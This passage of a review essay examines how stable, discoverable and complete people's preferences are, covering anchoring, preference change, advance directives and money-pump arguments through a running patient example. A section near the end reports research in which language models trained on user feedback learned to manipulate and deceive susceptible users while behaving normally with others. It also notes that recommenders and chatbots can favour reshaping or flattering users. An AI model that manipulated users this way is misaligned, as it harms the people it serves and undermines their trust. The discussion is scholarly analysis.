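Later experiments have mostly found weaker effects. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, quoted by Collins in *Replicating anchoring effects*, found very weak anchoring for ordinary goods and none for lotteries. Maniadis, Tufano and List repeated the experiment with the annoying sound in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer* and reported that they failed to replicate the effect. Uri, Joe and Leif (2013) replied on the blog Data Colada, in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, that the new results were entirely consistent with the old ones. Both can be right, because an imprecise study may fail to detect an effect without ruling it out.

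*On the effect of anchoring on valuations when the anchor is transparently uninformative* (Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof, 2020) reports a more precise estimate from a preregistered experiment in which 316 people in Amsterdam each received a bottle of wine. Each person rolled a ten-sided die twice to produce a price between €0 and €9.90, said whether they would sell the wine for that amount, and then named their lowest selling price. The fifth of participants with the highest anchors asked for only 7 per cent more than the fifth with the lowest. In the original study, the top fifth had offered two to three times as much as the bottom fifth, depending on the product. Ioannidis and colleagues estimate that adding €1 to the anchor raised the selling price by 2 cents, with a margin of error that excludes anything above 14 cents.

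*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis, finds that anchoring has a large effect overall, even after correction for publication bias, but that the effect shrinks or vanishes when the anchor is a random number or people have an incentive to answer well. The claim that a meaningless number can triple what people will pay for a familiar product therefore looks doubtful. This is only partly reassuring for the patient, because the numbers in a doctor's questions aren't random. The patient may reasonably take "Would you accept a 10 per cent risk?" as a hint about what other patients accept, in which case the shift in their answer is not entirely arbitrary.

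### Is there a stable preference to find?

Plott, who had failed to eliminate preference reversals in 1979, defended stable preferences in 1996 with his discovered preference hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, people facing an unfamiliar task respond impulsively and inconsistently at first. With practice, feedback and real incentives, they work out what they want, and their choices come to reflect a stable preference. Later still, they learn to take account of how other people will behave. If the hypothesis is right, laboratory anomalies would mostly come from people who are new to the task.

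Some evidence supports this. Two teams of economists eventually eliminated preference reversals in markets where people repeated the task, saw the results and paid heavily for being inconsistent. Dohmen and Gerasimou's participants also became more consistent with practice alone. But people can also become consistent by sticking to an invented answer, which heavy penalties for inconsistency would encourage.

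A more informative test is to start people off differently and see whether they end up in the same place. Ariely and colleagues auctioned the annoying sound to groups of six to eight people. Some groups had first considered an offer of 10 cents and others an offer of $1. Over nine rounds, bids converged within each group, but the low-anchor and high-anchor groups did not move closer to each other. For the longest sound, the low-anchor groups asked for an average of 67 cents and the high-anchor groups for $2.11. Ioannidis and colleagues also found that people's valuations of the wine moved closer to those of others in their market, especially when the market was larger. In both experiments, people may have been learning from the others in their group or market rather than discovering their own preferences. Still, the auction sessions lasted about 25 minutes and the wine experiment about 75,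 and a defender of Plott could fairly say that people need longer than that to discover a preference.

The economists Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden made a more fundamental objection in 2016. They argued that economists who try to correct people's choices for error picture each person as a rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell, and expect to find the agent's consistent preferences once the errors are removed. But psychology's explanations of how people perceive, remember, feel and reason include no such inner agent. Suppose a cafeteria customer takes cake when the cake is at the front and fruit when the fruit is. Even with perfect information, unlimited powers of reasoning and complete self-control, the customer might still find the cake more tempting when it is at the front, and it is hard to say what mistake they would be making.

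People can still make mistakes. If a patient misreads the survival figures, a doctor can correct the mistake without assuming anything about the patient's other preferences. The objection is to the further assumption that correcting every such mistake would leave a single consistent ranking.

### Asking people to correct themselves

Researchers can ask people which of their choices are mistakes instead of deciding for them. Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck (2022) first asked participants which rules, including transitivity and independence, they wanted their choices between lotteries to follow. Participants then made the choices, and when these broke a rule they had endorsed, they could change the choices, give up the rule or leave the conflict alone. Most participants endorsed the standard rules, and few endorsed rules that required the opposite. Many revised when they saw a conflict, usually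 by changing their choices and keeping the rule.

Daniel Benjamin, Mark Fontana and Miles Kimball (2020) took a similar approach with nearly 600 Cornell students making hypothetical decisions about investing for retirement. They split each axiom of expected utility theory into small steps, showed students where their answers conflicted, and asked whether and how they wanted to change them. On average, the revised answers fitted most of the axioms better. But in 1974 Slovic and Tversky gave written arguments for and against the independence axiom to people who had violated it, and hardly any of them were persuaded to accept it.

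These experiments give good evidence that many people regard some of their own inconsistencies as mistakes, which counts against the idea that any answer is as good as any other. They give weaker evidence that people had a consistent ranking all along. Suppose the patient whose choices among the three treatments form a cycle agrees that they should not. Transitivity does not determine which choice to reverse. The patient may recall what they really wanted, or may form a new preference to satisfy the rule. Researchers could test which happens by showing people their conflicts in different orders and checking whether they reach the same ranking. Some participants may also revise their choices because they think the experimenter expects it, but participants rarely endorsed the opposite rules, which suggests that they were not simply agreeing with everything.

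### When the comparison is hard

In *Simplicity Equivalents*, Oprea (2022) cites Nielsen and Rehbeck's findings as evidence that people break the axioms because applying them is complicated, not because they want to. Some economists now argue similarly that people have true valuations, but that hard comparisons push their answers away from them in predictable directions.

Shubatt and Yang (2026), in *Valuations Under Tradeoff Complexity*, asked 252 people to value pairs of lotteries with the same average payout. In one pair, the safer lottery gave a 20 per cent chance of $3 and the riskier one a 2 per cent chance of $30. In another, the safer lottery gave a 20 per cent chance of $27 and the riskier one an 18 per cent chance of $30. Participants valued the lotteries in four ways, which should all have ranked them in the same order.

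| What participants had to state | Lottery most people valued more highly when the riskier one was a long shot | Lottery most people valued more highly when the two were nearly alike |
|---|---|---|
| A sum as good, if won with a 20% chance | Riskier | Safer |
| A chance of winning $30 that is as good | Safer | Riskier |
| A sum as good, if won with a 50% chance | Riskier | Riskier |
| A chance of winning $40 that is as good | Safer | Safer |

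An observer who used only one of these questions could have drawn any of four conclusions about people's attitudes to risk.

Shubatt and Yang attribute the results to some lotteries being harder to compare than others. A 20 per cent chance of $3 is easy to compare with a 20 per cent chance of another sum, because only the sums differ. It is much harder to say what sum, at a 20 per cent chance, would be as good as a 2 per cent chance of $30. Any sum above $30 is clearly better and nothing at all is clearly worse, but a person may be unsure about everything in between. Their answer therefore moves from the fair figure of $3 towards the middle of that range, which makes the riskier lottery look more attractive than it is. If people are instead asked what chance of winning $30 would be as good as each lottery, the riskier lottery becomes the easy one to value and they overvalue the safer one.

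On this account, a single valuation is unreliable, but the difference between two valuations can still be informative if both comparisons are equally hard. The paired valuations that McGranaghan and colleagues used to test the common ratio effect do well by this standard. But Shubatt and Yang assume that a true valuation exists. They acknowledge that their data rule out only the combination of consistent preferences and unbiased errors, so one could give up consistent preferences rather than unbiased errors. A psychologist in Slovic's tradition would do so, and the four sets of valuations could not refute that view.

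Oprea tried to create a task with a known right answer by making a riskless "mirror" of each of a set of ordinary lotteries. The mirror of a 10 per cent chance of $25 pays 10 per cent of $25 for certain, with the components described separately, as in a lottery. It is worth exactly $2.50, and attitudes to risk cannot affect its value. People who value lotteries tend to overvalue small chances of a gain and undervalue large ones, and to do the opposite with losses. Oprea found the same pattern in the mirrors, 97 per cent as strong as in the lotteries. People who showed it in one task also tended to show it in the other, with a correlation of about 0.6. He concludes that most of what looks like a special attitude to risk is a response to complexity.

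Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn and colleagues disputed this in a 2025 comment on the published version of the experiment. They pointed out that most participants had made errors on the comprehension questions. Among those who made none, the usual pattern appeared for lotteries but largely disappeared for mirrors. Many of the others may have valued the mirrors as if they were lotteries. This weakens Oprea's conclusion considerably, although people who pass such checks may also be better at arithmetic, and valuing a mirror requires only arithmetic. The experiment shows that an answer to a misunderstood question can easily be mistaken for a preference, but it does not show that people's attitudes to risk are merely confusion.

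Complexity would also affect the patient differently from a participant who can work out a mirror's value with a calculator, because no calculation gives the right exchange rate between years of life and independence.

### Suggestions for a social media feed

Outside the laboratory, people increasingly describe what they want to software that then acts on it. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 400 people to describe the posts they would like to see on BlueSky. Half then answered questions from a language-model interviewer about the feed's purpose, its topics and the tone of the posts, and the interviewer also offered examples. The other half wrote a second description using a list of things to consider. Everyone then compared the feeds produced from their two descriptions.

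After the interview, 48 per cent preferred the new feed, 29 per cent preferred the one from their original description, and the rest had no preference. The written list made little difference: 33 per cent preferred the new feed and 28 per cent the original. The interview often brought out something people knew but hadn't thought to mention. For example, one participant had asked for news of "my community" and, when asked where that was, named north-east Ohio.

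In other cases the interviewer seems to have supplied the preference. Participants often echoed its suggestions, and some copied and pasted them into their answers. Popowski and colleagues conclude that people often construct their preferences during such an exchange, so suggestions shape what people want as well as help them express it. The interview also seems to have changed people's standards, because those interviewed gave lower ratings even to the posts from their original description.

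In an earlier trial of the system, this went wrong for one participant. They had asked for positive posts that would help them enjoy life, learn and discover new places, but by the end of the interview the description focused on learning about fashion. The participant preferred the original feed because it had more positive posts. Popowski and colleagues also noticed that people answered questions they had no strong feelings about, and that the system could give those answers too much weight. They recommend presenting suggestions as provisional, letting people mark an answer as tentative or "not sure", and letting them revise their answers after seeing concrete examples. The same precautions might suit people whose job is to rate a language model's answers, since they too may form their standards as they go.

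## Preferences that change or are discovered over time

Suppose a patient says in March that they would choose Surgery, and in September that they would choose Drug. Noise or the wording of the question might explain two different answers given a minute apart. Over six months, the patient may also have learned more about a taste they had all along, perhaps by spending a week on a rehabilitation ward. Their taste may have changed, perhaps because a close friend moved into a nursing home. Or they may have had the operation in between, and it may have changed what they care about.

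How the doctor should respond to the two answers depends on why they differ. If the patient was learning, the September answer is better informed and should replace the earlier one. If their taste changed, the September answer is more recent but no better informed. If the treatment changed their taste, the September answer depends partly on what the doctor did, so the doctor cannot simply aim to satisfy it.

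### Learning a fixed taste

Standard decision theory assumes that people already know how much they would like every outcome. In that case, asks Houlding (2008), in *Sequential Decision Making with Adaptive Utility*, why would anyone test-drive a car? The economist Richard Cyert and the statistician Morris DeGroot had proposed a theory for people who are unsure of their own preferences, which they set out in *Adaptive Utility*. In Houlding's version, the adaptive utility of an option x is

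au(x) = E_θ[u(x | θ)],

where θ stands for the person's true preferences and the expectation runs over their current beliefs about θ. Experience changes these beliefs by Bayes' rule, but θ itself stays fixed.

For a single choice, this makes no difference. A patient who thinks their weight on longevity, w, is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.6 should choose as if it were 0.5. Over a series of choices, however, it can be better to start with an option that looks inferior. Suppose that Combined, which is not the best treatment at any value of w, is the only one the patient can try before committing to a treatment, and that a trial takes up a tenth of the treatment period and reveals w. Choosing either Surgery or Drug immediately has an expected utility of 6.00. After the trial, the patient would choose Drug if w = 0.4, with a utility of 6.20, or Surgery if w = 0.6, with a utility of 6.40, for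 an average of 6.30. Starting with Combined is therefore worth 0.1 × 5.95 + 0.9 × 6.30, or about 6.27, which is more than choosing Surgery or Drug immediately. In *Some Examples of Adaptive Utility*, Cyert and DeGroot describe such exploration as an investment whose return is information.

There is some evidence that shoppers try unfamiliar brands partly to learn about them. Houlding describes a study by Erdem and Keane of laundry detergent purchases by 3,000 American households over three years. A model that included this deliberate exploration did only slightly better than one in which people always buy whatever seems best at the time, so the evidence is weak.

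The theory's averages depend on the scale used for each possible utility function. Doubling every utility at w = 0.6 doesn't change the patient's preferences at 0.6, but it does change the averages. Surgery and Drug tied at 6.00 before the doubling, but Surgery now leads 9.2 to 8.9. The computer scientist Craig Boutilier avoided this problem by assuming that the best and worst outcomes are the same under every possible utility function, which fixes a common scale. The patient's formula has this assumption built in, since a treatment that scores 10 for both longevity and independence has a utility of 10 whatever w is. Houlding drops the assumption and instead defines a common scale through hypothetical gambles in which chance decides both the outcome and the person's true preferences. Nobody can observe a choice between such gambles, and a patient might not be able to answer questions about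 them.

### Keeping the options open

Someone who expects to learn more has a reason to put off the decision. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied choices between menus from which the person will pick something later. He assumed that a menu is at least as good as any smaller menu it contains, and may be strictly better than each of its parts. He also assumed that if adding some options to a menu is worth nothing, adding them to any larger menu that contains it is worth nothing either. Someone whose preferences meet these conditions chooses menus as if they were uncertain about their own future tastes. If the patient will know w by the time they choose a treatment, the menu of Surgery and Drug is worth 6.30 and either treatment alone is worth 6.00, so they should give up as much as 0.30 to keep both available. Adding Combined to the menu is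 worth nothing, because they would never pick it.

An observer who sees only which menus a person chooses cannot distinguish how likely a taste is from how strong it would be. A small chance of a strong craving for steak and a large chance of a mild one can justify the same detour to a restaurant that serves both steak and salad. In *Preference for flexibility and random choice*, Ahn and Sarver show that an observer who also sees what the person later orders can identify both the likelihood and the strength, provided the person correctly anticipates their own choices. A diner who insists on a restaurant with both options and then orders steak every time may have misjudged their own tastes.

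Flexibility is valuable only if the person expects to be able to use it. Arlegi, Bourgeois-Gironde and Hualde (2020), in *On the aversion to incomplete preferences*, consider people who know they will still be unable to rank the options when they have to choose, and who dislike choosing in that condition. Such a person would rather have either option alone than both. A person who fears temptation also avoids the larger menu, but prefers only one of the smaller menus to it. Choices between menus can therefore show this difference even when choices between treatments would not.

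| What the patient expects when the time comes to choose | How they rank the menus |
|---|---|
| To know which treatment is better | Both treatments above Surgery alone and above Drug alone |
| To be tempted by Drug, against their present judgement | Surgery alone above both treatments |
| To be unable to rank the treatments, and to dislike choosing | Surgery alone and Drug alone each above both treatments |

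### Disagreeing with one's later self

When economists speak of changing utility functions, Shefrin (2025) notes, they typically mean that people appear to change their minds, for example by putting off until tomorrow what they had planned to do today. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, explained how this can happen to someone who learns nothing new. In his model, a person at date τ values a plan C at

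Φ_τ = ∫ λ(t − τ) u[C(t), t] dt,

where u is the utility the plan brings at date t and λ is a weight that depends on how far away that date is. As time passes, every date draws nearer and its weight changes.

For example, suppose that after the operation a session of physiotherapy lowers the patient's utility by 10 units on the day and raises it by 15 units a week later. The patient gives the present a weight of 1, next week 0.6 and the week after 0.54. A week ahead, the patient values the session at −6 + 8.1 = 2.1 and plans to go. On the day, the patient values it at −10 + 9 = −1, puts it off and plans to go next week instead. Strotz proves that in his model people stick to all such plans only if the weights fall by the same proportion in every period, λ(t) = kᵗ. A patient with weights of 1, 0.9 and 0.81 would plan to go and would still choose to go on the day.

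Someone who foresees the problem can bind themselves in advance, as Ulysses did when he had his sailors tie him to the mast. Strotz did this by taking his salary in twelve instalments instead of nine, although it meant forgoing interest. The alternative is to choose the best plan among those they will actually follow, which for the patient might mean shorter sessions. Strotz thought people would bind themselves more often if they were surer of their future tastes and opportunities. Uncertainty about these gives them a reason to keep their options open, which conflicts with binding themselves.

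### Different reasons at different times

The patient's friend in the nursing home may have changed their ranking without telling them anything new and without making them less patient. Dietrich and List (2009), in *A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change*, and again in *Where do preferences come from?* (2010), explain such changes by what a person has in mind. Options have properties, and at any time only some of these properties motivate the person. If M is the set of properties that currently do, then

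x ≽_M y if and only if the properties in M that x has weigh at least as much as the properties in M that y has.

The comparison of weights, which Dietrich and List call the weighing relation, stays the same throughout, and only M changes. Suppose Surgery has the property "adds many years", Drug has the property "no daily help needed", and the patient's weighing relation puts the second property above the first. In March the patient is thinking only about years, and prefers Surgery. By September they are thinking about both properties, and prefer Drug.

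This resembles the view that a person holds several conflicting rankings, but a single weighing relation has to account for all of them, which rules out some patterns. If the patient begins to care whether a treatment is experimental, and neither Surgery nor Drug is, their ranking of the two should not change. Dietrich and List prove that this condition, together with indifference between options that have the same motivating properties, characterises their model, provided that the intersection of any two possible sets of motivating properties is also a possible set. To predict a particular choice, an observer still needs a theory of which circumstances bring which properties to mind.

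One could describe the options in finer detail and treat all of this as learning, so that the patient has only revised the probability of each detail. Dietrich and List reply that a person who only ever learned would have no reason to restrict their own future choices. But a recovering alcoholic may refuse to enter a bar because they predict that the wine will tempt them once they are inside.

Their example suggests a test of whether a change in preference comes from learning. Someone who is learning about a fixed taste cannot expect their estimate of it to rise or fall on average. If the patient's best estimate of w is 0.5 today, the estimates they might hold next month must also average 0.5, because otherwise they should already have revised today's. The alcoholic and the patient who skips physiotherapy, however, know which way their preferences will change. A researcher could therefore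 ask people to forecast their own later answers. Failing to foresee a change would not prove that it came from learning, though, since people often wrongly assume that their present preferences will last.

### When the choice changes the taste

Treatment can also change what a patient cares about. Suppose w is 0.5 beforehand, so that Surgery and Drug tie. Needing daily help after surgery might make the patient value independence more, moving w to 0.45, while living at home with fewer years ahead might make them value time more, moving w to 0.55. In both cases, the patient would come to prefer the treatment they didn't choose. But if the patient gets used to the help and enjoys the extra years, the shifts go the other way, and they prefer whichever treatment they chose.

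| Effect on the patient | Treatment chosen | w afterwards | Utility of Surgery | Utility of Drug | Treatment then preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each choice undermines itself | Surgery | 0.45 | 5.8 | 6.1 | Drug |
| Each choice undermines itself | Drug | 0.55 | 6.2 | 5.9 | Surgery |
| Each choice endorses itself | Surgery | 0.55 | 6.2 | 5.9 | Surgery |
| Each choice endorses itself | Drug | 0.45 | 5.8 | 6.1 | Drug |

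A follow-up survey would find regret among patients who had either treatment when choices undermine themselves, and satisfaction in both groups when choices endorse themselves. Neither result would help a new patient choose between the treatments. Judging each treatment by the w it produces surprisingly favours the compromise, Combined, in the self-undermining case, because Combined does not turn the patient against it. If it leaves w at 0.5, its utility afterwards is 5.95, compared with 5.9 for Drug and 5.8 for Surgery.

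### Whose preference should count?

The philosopher L. A. Paul argued in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that people cannot assess some choices beforehand in the usual way. Having a first child, for example, teaches people something they could not have learned otherwise, and may change what they care about most. People who cannot know what an outcome would be like for them cannot give it a utility by imagining it. Paul suggests they should instead ask whether they want to find out what their life and preferences would become.

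Many critics replied that people can learn from others. The patient could talk to fifty people who have had the operation, and treat their own future utility as unknown, as in adaptive utility. Paul answers that choosing authentically includes trying to grasp one's own future from the inside, and that people who choose by others' reports give this up. A patient who can't imagine the outcome well might still sensibly prefer to rely on good statistics. But the self-endorsing case shows a limit to the statistics, because an operation that changes people's values can leave nearly all of them satisfied, even those who would have been horrified by the result beforehand.

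In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew treats the problem as one of combining the views of several people. The utility of an option is a weighted average of the utilities that the person's past, present and future selves give it:

U(x) = a₁u₁(x) + a₂u₂(x) + … ,

where the weights a₁, a₂, … add up to 1. Suppose the patient gives a weight f to the future self that each treatment would create, and the rest to their present self. In the self-undermining case, Surgery scores 6 − 0.2f, Drug 6 − 0.1f and Combined 5.95. Drug is best if f is below a half, and Combined is best if f is above it. In the self-endorsing case, Surgery is best for any f above zero.

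The proposal's result depends on f, and it is hard to see what could settle its value. The calculation also needs a common scale for the different selves, just as adaptive utility needed one for its possible utility functions. In the self-endorsing case, Surgery ranks highest only because it creates the more easily satisfied self, and critics doubt that this is a reason to have an operation. Giving weight to past selves also seems odd in some cases. The philosopher Richard Brandt imagined a six-year-old boy who decides he wants to ride a roller coaster on his fiftieth birthday, and few people think the man of fifty has any reason to go. Pettigrew can give the boy's wish a very small weight, but a past self who spent years working towards a goal seems to deserve more.

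Strotz had identified the same problem in 1955, when he called a person over time "an infinity of individuals". He suggested trusting people's plans for their own future as long as the plans do not start soon. This works for the physiotherapy, where the plan and the choice on the day differ only because of impatience. It works less well for treatment decisions, because the later self may know something about illness that the earlier self did not.

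### Wishes about future treatment

Doctors face this question whenever they consult an advance directive, a document in which a person states what treatment they would want if they could no longer decide. Ronald Dworkin argued in *Life's Dominion* (1993) that such instructions should bind doctors even if the person later develops dementia and seems content with a life they had rejected. The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser objected that this sacrifices the current patient's interests to the wishes of a person who no longer exists.

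The dispute matters because seriously ill patients do change their wishes. In *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill*, Murali, Poco and Malhotra (2025) reviewed 25 studies with a total of 5,711 patients, who had each stated their wishes at least twice. In 10 of the studies, at least half of the patients changed their goals or preferences at least once. General goals, such as living longer or avoiding pain, were no more stable than preferences about particular treatments.

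Among the 15 better studies, the share of patients who changed their answers rose by 7 percentage points with each extra round of questions. Murali and colleagues take this as a sign of how changeable such wishes are. But noise alone would produce the same pattern, because the measure counts any change at all. If a patient's wish never changed but one answer in ten was a slip, the chance of a recorded change would be 18 per cent with two rounds and 52 per cent with seven. The length of follow-up made no significant difference, although steadily drifting wishes would presumably produce more changes over longer periods.

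Some of the changes were associated with events in the patient's life, so not all of them look like noise. In individual studies, patients who had recently been in hospital tended to switch towards wanting to die at home, and those who felt hopeless moved towards comfort and away from living longer. In one study, patients who misunderstood their prognosis were more likely to switch towards aggressive treatment. In another, patients who began without a clear preference about where to die changed most. Age and gender made no detectable difference in any study that examined them. Planning future care in advance didn't reliably make wishes firmer, and one study found more change among patients who had planned.

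Some values are more stable than others. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* followed frail older people for 24 weeks and asked how important they found six aims of care. Remaining independent kept the same importance for 86 per cent of them, but extending life did so for only 61 per cent. For people like these, most of the movement in w would come from changes in how much they value longevity. The results may not apply everywhere, since *Exploring older people's end-of-life care preferences over time*, a review of similar research, found that most of it concerned white people living at home in North America or Europe.

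Murali and colleagues conclude that doctors should rely less on recorded wishes and do more to prepare patients and families to decide when the time comes. This is good advice for patients who will still be able to speak, but when a patient can't, somebody has to act on what they said before. A record is more useful for this if it covers several occasions and includes the patient's reasons. For example, if a patient refused an operation because they thought it could not help, and it now can, the family has good grounds to set the refusal aside. The family has much weaker grounds if the patient refused because they couldn't bear to depend on others.

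### Systems that can influence what people want

An adviser with some influence over a person's wishes can satisfy them in two ways, by serving the wishes or by changing them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, examine this problem for AI systems. Engineers usually train such systems to maximise a reward that stands for a person's preferences, and assume that these preferences stay fixed. Carroll and colleagues add a variable θ for the person's current state of mind, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action a, taken in situation s, leads to a new situation s′ and a new state of mind θ′ with probability

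T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a),

and the person evaluates the step by a reward function R_θ that depends on their state of mind. If no single course of action is best under every R_θ the person could come to have, the model does not determine what the system should do.

In their main self-endorsing example, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories, but if he saw them he would become a believer and want more. The first exposure has a reward of −100 by his original standards, and each later one +100 by his new standards. A system that adds up Bob's evaluations as they occur will therefore convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead. In a self-undermining example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his original ambition will push him into that life and keep him in it.

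Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives for such a system and find a flaw in each.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Favours making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can lock in old preferences, or make the person miserable for their sake |
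| Natural shifts reward | The one they would have had at each moment without the system | Gives up on helping people improve their preferences, and can still favour harmful influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, if their preferences develop as they would have without the system | Often allows only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, for the next step only | Misses delayed harm |
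| Privileged reward | One that somebody has declared correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Every one the person could come to have, each of which must rate the result at least as good as inaction | Often allows only inaction |

They argue that some current systems pursue objectives close to the more permissive ones. Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time roughly optimise real-time reward. Chatbots trained on people's ratings of finished answers roughly optimise final reward, which would help to explain why they flatter their users. Planning over a shorter period prevents some kinds of influence, including Bob's conversion, but encourages others, such as clickbait that attracts readers today and loses their trust later.

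Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, is a unanimity rule much like Bewley's inertia assumption, but it requires agreement across states of mind instead of probabilities. Like that assumption, it favours whatever treatment a patient already has, and it gives little guidance to a patient who has none.

Carroll and colleagues also point out that the mathematics cannot distinguish good influence from bad. With the same numbers, Bob could be a child who dislikes piano lessons and grows into an adult who is glad he had them. Whether the influence is good depends on how the change came about and whether the person would accept being changed in that way. Their model can express people's wishes about how they are changed only indirectly, because its reward functions do not evaluate the move from one state of mind to another. The model also assumes that the system knows how people's preferences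 develop. The deliberately simple examples prove that each objective can fail, but not how often it would in practice.

Later work tested part of the argument by experiment. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained language models on ratings from simulated users, and the models learned to manipulate users to get better ratings. Even when only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving normally with everyone else. Real people may be harder to manipulate than simulated ones, but the result suggests that average satisfaction is a poor safeguard, since a system could please most people honestly and still change what a few of them want.

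## Must a rational person be able to rank everything?

When a patient has thought for weeks and still cannot rank Surgery and Drug, the doctor can treat the gap as a fault in the patient's thinking or as a fact about what the patient values. Decision theorists who regard it as a fault mainly argue that people with gaps in their rankings can give something up and get nothing in return.

### Two swaps

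Suppose the hospital has booked the patient for improved Surgery, with an independence score of 4.2. It then offers Drug instead. The patient cannot rank the two, sees no reason to refuse, and swaps. A week later the hospital offers plain Surgery, with a score of 4, in place of Drug. The patient cannot rank these either, and swaps again. They now have an operation that is worse than the original at every weight in their range, and they could have kept the original by refusing both offers.

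Philosophers call a series of offers like this a money pump, because the person ends up paying for something they could have kept for free. *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences* (Bales, Cohen and Handfield, 2014) describes how the offers could continue indefinitely. The patient would presumably pay a small fee to replace plain Surgery with improved Surgery, and the hospital could then offer Drug again.

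In *Money-Pump Arguments*, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson (2022) defends completeness but concedes that the two swaps prove little. The patient doesn't have to accept either offer. A patient who knows about both in advance also has a reason to refuse the first, because accepting it could leave them with plain Surgery but not with anything they prefer to improved Surgery. Gustafsson's own argument for completeness uses this precaution against the patient.

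### Four offers and ten premises

Applied to the treatments, Gustafsson's argument needs four offers, and the patient knows about all of them from the start.

| Offer | If the patient accepts | If the patient refuses |
|---|---|---|
| First | Surgery with an independence score of 4.1 | The hospital makes the second offer |
| Second | Surgery with a score of 4.0 | The hospital makes the third offer |
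| Third | Drug, with its usual score of 7 | The hospital makes the fourth offer |
| Fourth | Drug with a score of 6.8 | The patient keeps Surgery with a score of 4.2 |

Gustafsson reasons backwards from the last offer, where the patient cannot rank the worse Drug against improved Surgery and so might take either. At the third offer, accepting gives them Drug for certain, while refusing might lead to the worse Drug and cannot lead to anything they prefer to Drug, so a cautious patient accepts. The second offer then amounts to a choice between plain Surgery and Drug, and the patient might take either. At the first offer, accepting gives them a score of 4.1 for certain, while refusing might lead to 4.0 and cannot lead to anything they prefer to that certain outcome. A cautious patient accepts again, and ends up a tenth of a point worse off than if they had refused all four offers.

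The argument has ten premises.

| Premise | What it means for the patient |
|---|---|
| Gaps survive small losses | A slightly worse version of at least one treatment still leaves the patient unable to rank the two |
| Symmetry | If the gap survives a slightly worse Surgery, it also survives a slightly worse Drug |
| Backward induction | The patient predicts their own later choices and takes them into account, at least while they have made no irrational choice |
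| Separability | Only what the patient can still get affects which choices are rational now |
| No net losses | Giving up improved Surgery and then choosing plain Surgery is irrational as a sequence |
| Decomposition | If a sequence of choices is irrational, and the patient's beliefs and preferences are not, at least one of the choices is irrational |
| Independence of the future | Whether a choice is rational does not depend on what the patient in fact does later |
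| Unexploitability | It is irrational to pay knowingly for what one could have kept for free |
| No luck | Preferences that would force the patient into irrationality in some possible situation are irrational in every situation |
| Possibility | Somebody could make the patient these four offers |

Gustafsson derives the need for precaution from four of these premises. Swapping improved Surgery for Drug and then Drug for plain Surgery is irrational as a sequence, so at least one of the swaps must be irrational. The second cannot be, because improved Surgery is no longer available by then and the patient ranks neither remaining treatment above the other. So the first swap must be irrational. Since its rationality cannot depend on what the patient does next, taking Drug is irrational even if the patient then keeps it.

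This conclusion is hard to accept if the patient is certain that they would keep Drug, because they then run no risk of ending up with plain Surgery, and they do not rank Drug below the operation they gave up. Gustafsson replies that this certainty makes no difference because the argument assumes nothing about the patient's beliefs. That is correct, but it is also a reason to doubt the argument's premises.

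Other objections are less serious. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew points out that people may think it unlikely that anyone will ever try to exploit them this way. Gustafsson answers that a person's rationality should not depend on which offers they happen to meet. Bales and colleagues argue that completeness demands the impossible, since finite minds cannot hold preferences over infinitely many outcomes. But for Gustafsson a preference is only a disposition to rank two options if one were to compare them, just as a calculator can add any two numbers without storing every sum. A patient who has not yet compared two treatments therefore has a gap, in this sense, only if the comparison would fail.

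### Keeping what one has

One defence is to refuse every swap that is not an improvement, as in Bewley's inertia assumption. The economist Michael Mandler shows in *Incomplete preferences and rational intransitivity of choice* (2005) that people with incomplete preferences can avoid losses this way, although their choices may look irrational. An observer who assumed that each of the patient's decisions showed a preference would find a harmless cycle, in which the patient appears to prefer plain Surgery to Drug, Drug to improved Surgery, and improved Surgery to plain Surgery.

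An earlier essay by Mandler is subtitled "rationality implies completeness or transitivity but not both". Preferences inferred from a person's choices are complete, but choices like the patient's make them intransitive. Judgements about which option is better may be transitive but leave some pairs of options unranked.

This may also explain why people cling to what they have. Behavioural economists usually assume that a person's preferences change with their possessions, which in effect treats a patient booked for Surgery and the same patient booked for Drug as two people. Mandler (2004) objects in *Status quo maintenance reconsidered* that this makes it impossible to judge whether a decision leaves the person better or worse off. If the patient instead has one unchanging but incomplete preference, improved Surgery is better for them than plain Surgery, whichever treatment they are booked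 for.

But someone who always keeps what they have can miss a guaranteed gain. Suppose the patient has plain Surgery and knows the hospital will offer Drug in exchange, and then improved Surgery in exchange for Drug. If they refuse Drug because it is not an improvement, they never get improved Surgery. A patient who looks ahead would accept Drug, since they could then choose between Drug and improved Surgery. A contributor to the online discussion *Why not subagents* makes the same point about someone trading pizzas.

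Sometimes there is also no status quo to keep. In a puzzle by the philosopher Brian Hedden, which Seamus Bradley discusses, a traveller cannot rank a safari against a scuba-diving holiday. On Monday the traveller puts $50 in either the box with the safari tickets or the box with the scuba tickets, and on Tuesday they choose a box. If they put the money with the safari tickets and then choose scuba diving, they miss out on $50 they could have had with the same holiday. Looking ahead on Monday does not help, because putting the money with the scuba tickets carries the same risk. To be sure of getting the $50, the traveller needs some way for Monday's choice to affect Tuesday's.

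### Letting earlier choices settle later ones

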